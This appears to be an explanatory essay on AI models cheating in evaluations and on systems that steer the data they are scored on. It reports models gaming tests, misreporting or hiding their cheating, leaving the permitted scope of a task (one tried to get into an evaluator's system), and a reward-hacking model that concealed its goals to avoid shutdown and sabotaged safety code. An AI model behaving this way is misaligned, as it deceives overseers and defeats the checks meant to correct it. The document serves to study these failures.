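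The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports on tests of hacking skill. In each test, a model has to find a hidden string in a simulated environment while staying within a stated scope. A second language model reads the record of each run and flags attempts to leave the scope or break a rule. This second model can miss cases, so the reported cheating rates are lower bounds. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives figures for five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was flagged in 67 of 475 runs.

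CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives a model a difficult task and plants an answer where the model will come across it. The tasks fall into ten categories, from mathematics to professional work, according to Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026). No instruction forbids using the answer, but the researchers count deliberate use as cheating.

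In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) instead gave models tasks that they could not pass honestly. Each of the 20 small programming tasks had a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. The researchers told the models to write a function that followed the specification, said that the task was accepted when all tests passed, and prohibited changes to the test file. They counted it as cheating if a model changed the file or wrote code that satisfied the contradictory test. Five models each made 120 attempts. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

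The security company Gray Swan publishes a broader comparison covering 25 scenarios and some newer models, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the results. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, Gray Swan says it funds its public assessments itself and controls their conclusions, although it developed 12 of its tests with Nvidia, whose models it also ranks.

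| Measurement | Opportunity to cheat | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, rates from The Decoder | Breaking the stated rules of a hacking task | 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 14.1% (GPT-5.4) |
| CheatBench, reported by Infobae | Using a planted answer that no rule forbids | 48.2% (Astra) | 81.5% (Grok 4.6) |
| Ozer and Nti | Satisfying a test that contradicts the specification | 0% (Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5) | 86% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
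| Gray Swan, reported by Fakti.bg | Raising the score without completing the task, in 25 scenarios | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

These rates measure different things, so comparing them across rows is misleading. In CheatBench, a model might reasonably assume it is allowed to use a file in its workspace, but some models recognised the problem and went ahead anyway. After seven failed attempts to design a protein, one of Anthropic's Opus models found another agent's designs, wrote that it should not look at or copy them, and then opened the file. Rates also vary by task for the same model. Infobae reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of certain game tasks and 100% of knowledge-work scenarios such as preparing reports. Some of the variation between models may come from the tools they ran in, since CheatBench tested several inside their companies' own coding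 tools, according to 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*.

The wording of instructions also affects how often models cheat. After the main experiment, Ozer and Nti added one sentence to the instructions, stating that the specification takes priority if a test contradicts it. They ran seven models through 280 more attempts and found no cheating. Two of those models had cheated in 69% and 100% of attempts under the original wording. Much of the measured cheating may therefore have been a choice between conflicting instructions, in which most models gave more weight to the tests. That choice still matters because customers' instructions usually contain conflicts. The models that cheated in the registered experiment clearly disclosed the conflict in only 27% of cases, although they recognised it in their reasoning in 95%.

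A model can also have a low cheating rate because it lacks the skill to exploit anything. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a set of tasks for studying reward hacking, therefore measures confirmed cheating as a share of the answers that pass the visible tests. Suppose a weak model passes in 10 of 100 attempts, 5 of them by cheating, and a strong model passes in 90 of 100, 9 of them by cheating. The weak model cheats in 5% of its attempts and the strong model in 9%, but cheating accounts for 50% of the weak model's passes and 10% of the strong model's.

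Whether more capable models appear to cheat more depends on how cheating is measured. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a parser for a data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features but not a held-out set of tests that combined the features as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but results on the held-out tests were worse, with the largest gaps for smaller models. *SpecBench* uses this gap to measure reward hacking. However, *Countdown-Code* warns that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not in itself evidence of hacking. A small model may have written a program whose parts do not work together. AISI, which instead counts attempts to break rules, found no clear trend with capability and attributes the differences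 between models largely to how developers trained them.

Difficulty has a clearer effect. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested nine coding models on 20 tasks known to be hard, taken from large open-source projects such as the Linux kernel. Gui removed the later versions of the code from each project's history and cut off the network, so there was no answer to find. Nearly every model searched for one anyway. Typically, a model made an honest attempt first and searched the project's history when it got stuck. Some then searched the storage beneath the history, and some searched the rest of the machine. Models rarely looked for answers on the easier problems. AISI's most extreme case also involved a task that was impossible, because its staff had set it up wrongly. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation system.

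Asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable check. When AISI asked, models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning did not help much either. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of an unauthorised action in 40% of cases. Stated attitudes are also a poor guide. GPT-5.6 Sol never endorsed a shortcut in Ozer and Nti's written dilemmas, yet it had the highest cheating rate in their registered coding experiment.

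### When an exploit corrupts the measure

Cheating can make a measurement useless even when evaluators catch much of it. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI systems, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR usually reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time.

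METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. On one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate is more than 270 hours. If it discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

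The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of about 24, and each way of treating cheating has a flaw. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model for work it did not do. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. If models cheat most on hard tasks, as Gui found, discarding cheating attempts will usually remove the results that matter most for finding the limit of a model's ability.

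METR does not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still judged that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading systems, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication, although METR says that the review did not alter its conclusions. A customer who compares models by raw pass rates would have counted the same exploits as skill, because pass rates do not distinguish between the two.

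### From one exploit to wider misbehaviour

Tests of released models do not show where the cheating came from. Gui argues that models learned it as a shortcut in training environments that accidentally contained the answers. This would explain why models from different companies searched in similar ways, but Gui did not have access to their training. NDTV's *Leading AI Models Cheat But Don't See It As Wrongdoing* quotes a broader explanation from Jeffrey Ladish, the director of the nonprofit Palisade Research. He says that developers reward what looks good to them, which unintentionally gives models a reason to lie and cheat.

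IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a study in which Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues built four flawed training environments. In one, the model graded its own answers and was audited only occasionally. In another, the reward for a summary depended on how many words it shared with a reference text. The researchers trained several kinds of language model with ordinary reinforcement learning and never told them to cheat, but in almost every case the models learned to exploit the flaw.

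Models first graded themselves falsely by chance, received a reward for it and then did it more often. When they wrote summaries, overlapping words earned reward from the start, so they did not have to discover that exploit during training. Models that learned exploits used them on new tasks and found other exploits more easily. A "student" model trained on the outputs of a model that cheated also cheated more. Cheating often increased while performance on the real task improved, so a developer who saw only the improvement could easily have missed it.

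In a study published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether learning to cheat on programming tasks changes how a model behaves elsewhere. MPost's *Anthropic Study Reveals Claude AI Developing Deceptive Behaviors Without Explicit Training* (2025) outlines the method. The researchers took a model that had learned only from text and gave it more text describing ways to pass programming tests without solving the problem. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real tasks from earlier Claude training runs, choosing tasks open to at least one of these exploits, and the model learned to use the exploits.

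The researchers also tested the model for behaviour they had not trained, such as deceiving users, evading monitoring and cooperating with imaginary cyberattackers. This misbehaviour rose sharply when the model learned to hack the reward. When the model worked as a coding assistant on the research project, it sabotaged the code in 12% of trials, in ways that could make reward hacking and other misbehaviour harder to detect. When the researchers asked it simple questions, such as what its goals were, 50% of its responses contained reasoning in which it pretended to share its developers' aims. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes one example. In its private reasoning, the model gave its real goal as hacking Anthropic's servers and concluded that admitting this would lead to its shutdown. It then told the user that it wanted to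 help people.

Anthropic tried to repair the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model then behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in programming work, so a developer who tested it only by chatting would have thought the repair had succeeded.

Changing the instructions during training worked much better. Developers cannot find and close every loophole, so the researchers left the loopholes open and told the model it was allowed to use them, a technique they call inoculation prompting. Models trained with permission to hack showed far less misbehaviour in other settings, while models trained under strict warnings against hacking showed the most. The researchers explain this by saying that a model that hacks despite a prohibition learns to be the kind of system that breaks rules, which carries over to lying and sabotage, whereas a model that hacks with permission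 is following its instructions. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says it already uses the technique.

Both halves of the result depend on the set-up, in which the researchers supplied descriptions of the exploits and chose vulnerable tasks, so the study does not measure how often ordinary training produces sabotage. But separate selection for each behaviour can't easily explain the spread, since nobody rewarded the model for sabotaging safety research or lying about its goals. The spread fits the earlier point that responses in one network share parameters. The replicator equation leaves out the effect of the prompts. The same exploit, rewarded in the same way, led to different behaviour elsewhere depending on how the instructions presented it.

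### What motive training leaves behind

A model that cheats may only be acting out of habit, or it may have one of the fitness-seeking motives mentioned earlier. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the main ones. Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems safe even if their motives are bad.

The most familiar of these systems is the reward-seeker, which aims for high reward on the current episode (its current attempt at a task). A similar system aims to have training reinforce each of its actions. Another aims to have its developers keep using it after training, whatever reward it gets. In ordinary training these aims go together, because high reward leads to reinforcement, and reinforcement gives a pattern of thinking more influence over the released model.

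*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that training favours a motive if pursuing it would cause the model to be selected. A motive's fitness can therefore depend on how the model pursues it. For example, a model that wanted a large reward to appear in the log files could edit the files without affecting the reward that training uses, and training would then give it no credit for the edit.

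The motives have different consequences after release. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that most fitness-seekers would be safer than a schemer, a model that behaves well in training in order to pursue a long-term goal later. It would take little to satisfy many of them, and a model that cares only about its own episode has little reason to protect another copy that is cheating. A model that wants to stay in use is most like a schemer, because it has reason to hide misbehaviour, including other copies' misbehaviour.

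The main near-term risk the essay describes is work that looks good only where someone can check it. Research on AI safety is especially hard to check, so an AI system that seeks good scores might produce convincing papers of little value. Redwood Research acknowledges that fitness-seeking is not the only possible cause. A model may also do poor work in such fields because training gave it too little feedback to learn to do better, or because it made little effort.

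Redwood Research reports that current models routinely take unintended actions to score well, and calls their misalignment "still somewhat incoherent". It describes its analysis of how fitness-seeking could lead to humans losing control as speculative, and says much of it might be wrong. It is also unsure whether people who never communicate with a model could still sway it with the prospect of future rewards, and whether developers could make fitness-seekers cooperate by giving them what they want. It doubts that systems capable of taking over would still be fitness-seekers, since competition and reflection might have given them more ambitious goals.

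The best-known objection to this line of thought comes from Alex Turner, who argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward shapes a model without normally becoming the model's goal. Reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, those computations probably deal with rubbish and bins. The robot need not represent the reward at all, let alone want it. Training could produce a desire for reward only if thoughts about reward were already helping to produce rewarded actions.

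The same reasoning applies to cheating. A coding model that has often found answers in a project's history may have learned to look there when it gets stuck, just as it learned to rerun a failing program. This habit would be harmful, but it would not involve caring about scores. Turner's argument is about what happens by default, so it doesn't rule out that some training makes a model care about reward.

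Defenders of the fitness-seeking hypothesis can reply that language models are unlike the robot. Their training data covers tests, grading and reinforcement learning, so they can already produce thoughts about how someone will check their work, and training can strengthen those thoughts. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. Working out what a grader checks should also help on any graded task, whereas a habit helps only in situations like those that produced it. Redwood Research therefore regards fitness-seeking motives as simple goals that generalise well across training.

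The strength of this reply depends on how much such a goal reduces what a model has to learn. A model with the goal of scoring well still has to learn nearly everything else, such as how to write a compiler or where a test is weak. If a loose collection of habits is as easy to learn and scores as well, there is no strong reason to expect training to favour the goal. Nobody has measured how much the goal reduces what a model has to learn, and the reduction may differ between a model trained on one kind of task and one trained on thousands.

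Turner's account more easily explains the effect of inoculation prompting, where changing the instructions changed what else the model learned even though the reward and the exploit stayed the same. If reward simply became the model's goal, the instructions should make no such difference. The result does not rule out fitness-seeking, though, and Redwood Research recommends inoculation prompting to prevent it. If the instructions ask for the hack, a model can earn the reward by doing what its developers want, so training is less likely to favour a model that cares about the reward instead.

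Ozer and Nti's extra sentence is similarly ambiguous. Once told that the specification took priority, the models stopped satisfying the contradictory test, as a model that wants to follow instructions would. But a model that wants reward would do the same if it took the sentence as information about how someone would grade the work. In half of each model's original attempts, the instructions also stated that a human auditor would review every change to the files. A model that wants to stay in use should cheat less under this warning, but the effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This is only weak evidence against that motive, because a model may not have believed the warning or may not have regarded its solution as cheating.

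Better tests would put habit and score-seeking in conflict. A developer could truthfully tell a model that an unfamiliar kind of answer will now earn reward, without first training it on such answers. A model that seeks reward and believes the developer should switch at once, while a model acting from habit should switch only after further training. A comment on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests a related measure, how long a model takes in training to start exploring the behaviour that earns reward. A quick start would be most informative if the behaviour had no other use, because otherwise a model that was only trying to be helpful might try it too.

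Redwood Research argues that if a model hacks in ways that resemble nothing in its training, it was probably actively looking for ways to score well. The transfer that IBM Research reports is some evidence for this, but exploits in different environments can have much in common, and a broad habit of looking for shortcuts could produce the same result.

Developers may lose evidence of cheating by acting on it. If they retrain or discard every model they catch cheating, they favour both models that do not cheat and models that cheat without getting caught. METR regarded the open misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol as partly reassuring, since it suggested OpenAI would notice more serious problems too. METR added that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

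## Systems that change the data they are scored on

A system that deals with people can raise its score by changing the people it is scored on, much as the advertising program made adverts more popular by enlarging them. Suppose a news site scores the program that recommends its articles by how often it correctly predicts what a visitor will click. Half of the visitors have settled habits, and the program predicts 90% of their clicks. The other half have varied tastes, and it predicts only 60% of theirs, so its accuracy is 75%. If dull recommendations drive away visitors with varied tastes until they make up a tenth of the audience, accuracy rises to 87%, although the program is no better at predicting anyone.

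In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named the general effect auto-induced distributional shift, which is a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own outputs. The mix of visitors may change, as in the example, or the same visitors may come to want and click different articles. Statisticians call the first covariate shift and the second concept shift.

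Such changes can be useful. A device that warns drivers of collisions is meant to make its own predictions false. Other shifts do harm without improving any score. Krueger and colleagues cite a medical model that predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma, because doctors had been treating those patients more aggressively. If a hospital relied on the prediction and gave them less care, it would endanger them and make the prediction wrong. On the news site, by contrast, the shift improves the score, and the accuracy figure does not show how the recommender achieved it.

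### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive being present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the score. It is revealed to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to show the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise, it is hidden from that learner. It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way.

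On the news site, a recommender has an incentive to drive away visitors with varied tastes, because their clicks are harder to predict. This incentive is hidden from a learning algorithm that adjusts the recommender only to predict the current click better, because the algorithm doesn't account for how today's recommendations affect who visits next week. If a manager compares several recommenders after a month and keeps the most accurate, that choice does reflect changes in the audience, even if the manager doesn't realise it. Adding the manager can therefore reveal the incentive. Even then, the recommenders might not pursue it, perhaps because working out which articles drive people away is too difficult.

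More capacity or training can lead a system to pursue a revealed incentive, but only a change in how the system learns or in how people choose among systems can reveal a hidden one. Developers already hide some incentives on purpose. For example, they keep test questions out of a model's training data because the model would score better if it memorised them.

Hiding an incentive is weaker than forbidding the behaviour, because a recommender with no incentive to change its readers' opinions may still change them by accident. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive to rewarding the recommender for keeping opinions as they are, because people should be able to change their minds when they read a good argument.

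### Stable and optimal predictions

The theory of performative prediction describes the same kind of influence mathematically. A prediction is performative if making it changes the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself wrong. In *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) note that if a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers will fill it.

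Let θ stand for the settings of a predictive model, and let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results once people use that model. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on one item of data z. Performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ)

The settings θ appear twice in the performative risk, once in the loss and once in the source of the data. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that the stable model produces. A developer who retrains a stable model on fresh data gets the same model back.

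A version of an example by Perdomo and colleagues illustrates the difference with numbers. Suppose 70% of a group of visitors would click an article if the site's prediction had no effect on them. The more confident the site is of a click, the more prominently it displays the article. This adds to the click rate one fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%. The score is the mean squared error, so lower is better.

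| Predicted click rate | Actual click rate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 0.2500 |
| 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.1875 |
| 83.3% (optimal) | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The stable prediction is correct. It still influences the visitors, since only 70% would click without it, but the calculation that produces it doesn't reward that influence, because it takes the current visitors as given and finds the best prediction for them. The optimal prediction is wrong by almost seven percentage points, yet it has the lower error because the exaggeration leads more visitors to click, and a click with a 77% chance is easier to predict than one with a 75% chance.

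Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into learning and steering. Learning reduces the loss on the data that the current model produces, while steering moves the data to where the loss is smaller. Switching from the stable prediction to the optimal one raises the loss on the current data by 0.0069, because 83.3% is a poor prediction for visitors who click 75% of the time. Steering lowers the loss by 0.0111, which leaves a net reduction of 0.0042. The prediction is optimal only as measured by this loss, and visitors gain nothing from the reduction.

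At a stable point, the developer finds no reason in the data to doubt the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. A developer can check for stability by collecting current data and looking for a better model, but cannot tell from those data how well another model would score after changing the audience in its own way.

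*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) rejects the idea that research on performative prediction only restates Goodhart's law. The two differ in simple cases. For example, a traffic forecast can empty a road even if nobody has made the forecast's accuracy a target.

### When repeated retraining settles down

Long before machine learning, economists debated whether stable predictions exist. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible, because any authoritative forecast would change the economy. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that some forecast will come true even after publication if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. Suppose both are numbers between 0 and 1. The outcome can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so at some forecast the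 two must be equal. In the click example, they are equal at 75%.

That argument shows that a stable forecast exists, but not that retraining will find it. Perdomo and colleagues analysed a developer who repeatedly fits the best model to the data that the previous model produced. They proved that this process converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

ε limits how far the data can move, on average, for each unit of change in the model's settings. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or the settings change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.4, five rounds reduce the distance to about 1% of what it was. In the click example, the factor is 0.2, so a site that starts by predicting 50% moves to 70%, then 74%, then 74.8%.

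Without the condition, retraining may never settle. Suppose drivers all avoid a road when an app predicts congestion and all take it when the app predicts none. Each retrained model then predicts the opposite of the last, and the predictions alternate forever. Perdomo and colleagues found that dropping any one of their assumptions can prevent retraining from converging, although it can still converge in some cases that violate them.

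The theory of performative prediction assumes that a model's loss has a single curved minimum in its weights, which is not usually true of neural networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the theory for data that depend on a network's predictions rather than its weights. This suits a recommender better, because its users see only what it recommends.

Stable and optimal models are close together when the data respond weakly to the model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. When the response is strong, this bound allows a wide gap, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) emphasises that a stable model can have a much higher performative risk than the optimal one. *Performative Power* (2022) connects the gap to market position. A firm with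 little power to steer its users cannot do better than ordinary learning from observed data. A monopoly can have a great deal of this power, which competition and outside options reduce.

Ordinary retraining therefore leads towards the stable prediction of 75%, if it converges. But a company might release several models to separate groups of visitors and keep the one with the lowest error. Each model's error would then be measured on visitors it had already influenced. The company would be ranking the models by performative risk, and would keep a model that predicted 83.3% if there was one.

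### When the forecast guides a decision

Steering can be much more harmful if somebody acts on the prediction. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives an example in which a person must choose between two actions, the first with a 50% chance of success and the second with a 25% chance. An adviser predicts each action's chance of success, and the person takes the action with the higher prediction. The adviser's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurs.

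An honest adviser sends the person to the action with a 50% chance of success and expects a score of log 0.5, or −0.69. If the adviser claims that this action has only a 20% chance, the person will take the 25% action instead. The adviser predicted that action accurately, so its expected score rises to −0.56. The lie halves the person's chance of success, and the scoring rule never penalises it because nobody finds out what the rejected action would have done.

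Under this standard scoring rule, a predictor gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes, provided its predictions cannot affect events. Hudson explains that all such rules also give higher expected scores when outcomes are more predictable, which is harmless until the predictor has some influence over those outcomes.

Training usually adjusts a predictor as though its predictions did not affect the outcomes, so something further is needed for the predictor to exploit its influence on them. Hudson lists several ways this could happen. The system might search through possible predictions for the one with the best expected score, or generalise badly when it moves from historical data to live decisions. A developer might use a training method other than gradient updates, or selection among whole systems might favour those that steer outcomes. Krueger and colleagues tested this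 last possibility directly.

### Two small tests

Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues had already raised the problem in *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, presented at a workshop on safe machine learning. The full paper added "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner can be expected to pursue any incentive revealed to it. Each test lets a learner improve its later scores by changing the environment, and the learner fails if it does so.

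In the supervised learning test, a learner predicts two random numbers in every round, both with a mean of zero. The best prediction is zero for both. The first number always has a variance of 1. The second has a variance of σ², unless the learner's prediction for the first number in the previous round was above 0.5, in which case its variance drops to zero.

Predicting just over 0.5 instead of zero adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round. It removes σ² from the expected error in the next round, so it lowers the total error over time when σ² is greater than 0.25. If σ² is 1, a learner that always predicts zero has a total expected error of 2 per round, while one that always predicts just over 0.5 has about 1.25.

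Gradient training does not lead the learner to this trick. Within each round, the error falls as the prediction moves towards zero, so every adjustment pushes the prediction that way. The trick's benefit, an easier number to predict, comes a round later, and the algorithm cannot trace it back to the earlier prediction.

The reinforcement learning test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The reward in each step depends on both moves:

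| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more than cooperating in the current step, but cooperating raises the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −1/2.

In this game, the designers want the agent to defect. They set it to maximise only its current reward, a property called myopia, so that it has nothing to gain from changing its future environment. Cooperation is a sign that the myopia has failed. It is harmless in the game, but on a news site the same kind of investment in future reward could mean influencing readers now to make them more predictable later.

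Krueger and colleagues first ran ordinary learning algorithms, which almost always passed both tests. They then added population-based training, which developers use to tune learning settings automatically. An inner loop trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, an outer loop scores them all and replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The copies include both the learned parameters and settings such as the learning rate, and the outer loop then makes small random changes to the settings.

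With this outer loop, learners often failed both tests, although the measure of performance had not changed. They failed only when the population was large enough and the interval between rounds of copying was short. The researchers had expected both effects. A large population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that does well by changing its environment, and frequent copying gives the outer loop more chances to spread it.

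### Why copying reveals the incentive

An obvious explanation is that the outer loop has a longer horizon. The inner loop adjusts a learner after each step, but the outer loop scores it only at the end of an interval, when its reward depends on what it did the step before. Krueger and colleagues tested this by replacing population-based training with an outer loop that used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to maximise the total reward over an interval. Cooperation appeared when the interval was longer than one step and disappeared when it was exactly one step, so a longer horizon is enough to reveal the incentive.

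Long intervals cannot be the whole explanation, because population-based training produced cooperation even with intervals of one step. The other proposed cause is a correlation between an agent's current policy and its previous move. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step ago, so it is probably receiving the higher reward that follows cooperation. The outer loop copies agents with high rewards, and many of these are cooperators.

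The paper's appendix illustrates this with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. One of them switches to defection and earns 1/2, the most in the group, so the outer loop copies it over another agent. In the next step, the new defector earns 1/2 because the agent it replaced cooperated, but the original defector earns −1/2. One step later, both defectors earn −1/2 while the three cooperators still earn 0. If the agents learn nothing in between, the outer loop then copies cooperators over the defectors, and within a few steps the whole group is cooperating again.

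By the same arithmetic, an agent that switches to cooperation among four defectors earns −1, the lowest reward in the group, and the outer loop immediately overwrites it. With one-step intervals, the correlation can preserve cooperation that is already common, but it does not explain how cooperation could spread from a single agent. This problem did not arise in the experiments, because the agents started with varied, random tendencies to cooperate.

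Krueger and colleagues also found that the correlation could cause failures without any outer loop. They tested Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. They set it to consider only the current reward and to choose a random action 10% of the time. If an agent were equally likely to have cooperated or defected on its previous move, defecting would earn an average reward of 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would learn to defect.

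But a Q-learning agent tends to repeat its last action, so it usually defects after defecting, which earns −1/2, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. Whenever its estimate for defection rises above its estimate for cooperation, the agent starts defecting steadily and earns −1/2 a step, which lowers the estimate for defection again. In three of five runs, the two estimates stayed close and the agent cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time.

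In a larger set of 30 runs, which included these five, 10 agents mostly cooperated. The behaviour persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. However, they had first given each agent an artificial memory of earning −1/2 by defecting and set its previous move to cooperation. Without this preparation, the agents always learned to defect. So the Q-learning result shows that an apparently myopic algorithm can fail, but it gives no reason to think such failures are common.

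### A simulated news recommender

To see whether the tests predict behaviour in a more realistic setting, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender places one type of article at the top of the page, and the user clicks on something. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict the click.

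Two rules make the users change. Users of a given type return more often if they liked the top article and less often if they did not. Each time they see a top article, their interest in its topic also increases, whether or not they click. This second rule is based on the illusory truth effect, the finding that people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before.

The experiment consisted of 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, with and without an outer loop that selected for accuracy every ten steps. The loop only copied recommenders and did not tune their settings. With the loop, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but the mix of users and the users' interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of user.

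Greater accuracy might have caused greater change, since a more accurate recommender shows people more of what they like. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Those with the outer loop caused less change than those without it when accuracy was below 60%, and more when it was above 60%. The researchers interpret this as a sign that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive.

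This evidence is weaker than the results of the unit tests. The simulated users change under any recommender, so the experiment can show only that selection adds to the change. Changes also build up over time, and recommenders with the outer loop reached high accuracy earlier, so they may have had longer to influence users before the comparison. A control in which the outer loop copied recommenders at random, like the one in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, would have helped isolate the effect of selecting for accuracy.

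In the simulation, the pattern also depended on the initial audience being roughly balanced and on users' loyalty changing faster than their interests. The main experiment used a rate of 0.03 for loyalty and 0.003 for interests, though the two are not directly comparable because they govern different mechanisms. Real users may not change in either of these ways.

### Moving learners between environments

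Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which runs one copy of the environment for each learner and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. In the repeated dilemma, an agent that cooperates still gives up 1/2, but the extra reward of 1 now goes to whichever agent occupies that copy next. Because cooperating now helps a rival, the outer loop no longer favours cooperation. If there are more learners than steps in an interval, the outer loop scores each learner before that learner returns to a copy it has changed.

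In both tests, the remedy reduced failures nearly to the level seen in ordinary learners. It also stopped Q-learning agents from settling on cooperation, because an agent's current policy no longer matched the previous move in its environment. The main exception was a population of ten with one-step intervals, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

In the news simulation, context swapping failed. All copies of the site began with the same audience, but the audiences came to differ as the recommenders influenced them. A recommender that moved from copy to copy therefore had to predict the clicks of differently changed users at every step. Swapping mainly slowed learning when there was no outer loop, and it made no significant difference to how fast or how far the users changed when there was one.

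Krueger and colleagues concluded that the method does not suit environments that diverge. This is a serious limitation, because divergence is a normal result of influencing people. The method also assumes that the copies do not affect one another, but readers of different versions of a news site may talk to each other. A different approach, which does not depend on copies, is to design the system without channels of influence.

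### What later work adds

Later research has supported the basic argument more than it has tested the specific findings. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders trained to optimise over long periods. Such systems have a direct incentive to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, because their objective includes future satisfaction, and no outer loop is needed to reveal this incentive. In simulations, they estimated from records of past interactions how users' preferences would respond to a new recommender. They suggest comparing the estimated shift with a "safe" one, such as the shift users would undergo if the system left them alone.

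Hudson's experiments change how predictions are scored. Two or more advisers predict the same outcomes, and each one's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. An adviser that steers the person towards a predictable action raises every adviser's accuracy equally, so it gains no advantage. In a toy environment, training with this score prevented manipulation. It also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, faster and more completely than taking away the incentive did. This is limited evidence that the behaviour comes from the scoring and selection process.

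Showing that predictions change people is easier than showing that a system has learned to benefit from the change. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes these performative effects as common wherever predictions concern people. A recommender that changed its readers' tastes by accident would produce them too.

Researchers also disagree about the direction of the change. In the unit tests, the environment becomes easier for a learner that exploits it. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that exploitation in the real world tends to undermine itself, because people, institutions and other algorithms adapt to it. They imagine booking systems that make phantom restaurant reservations to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and the patterns the booking systems relied on disappear.

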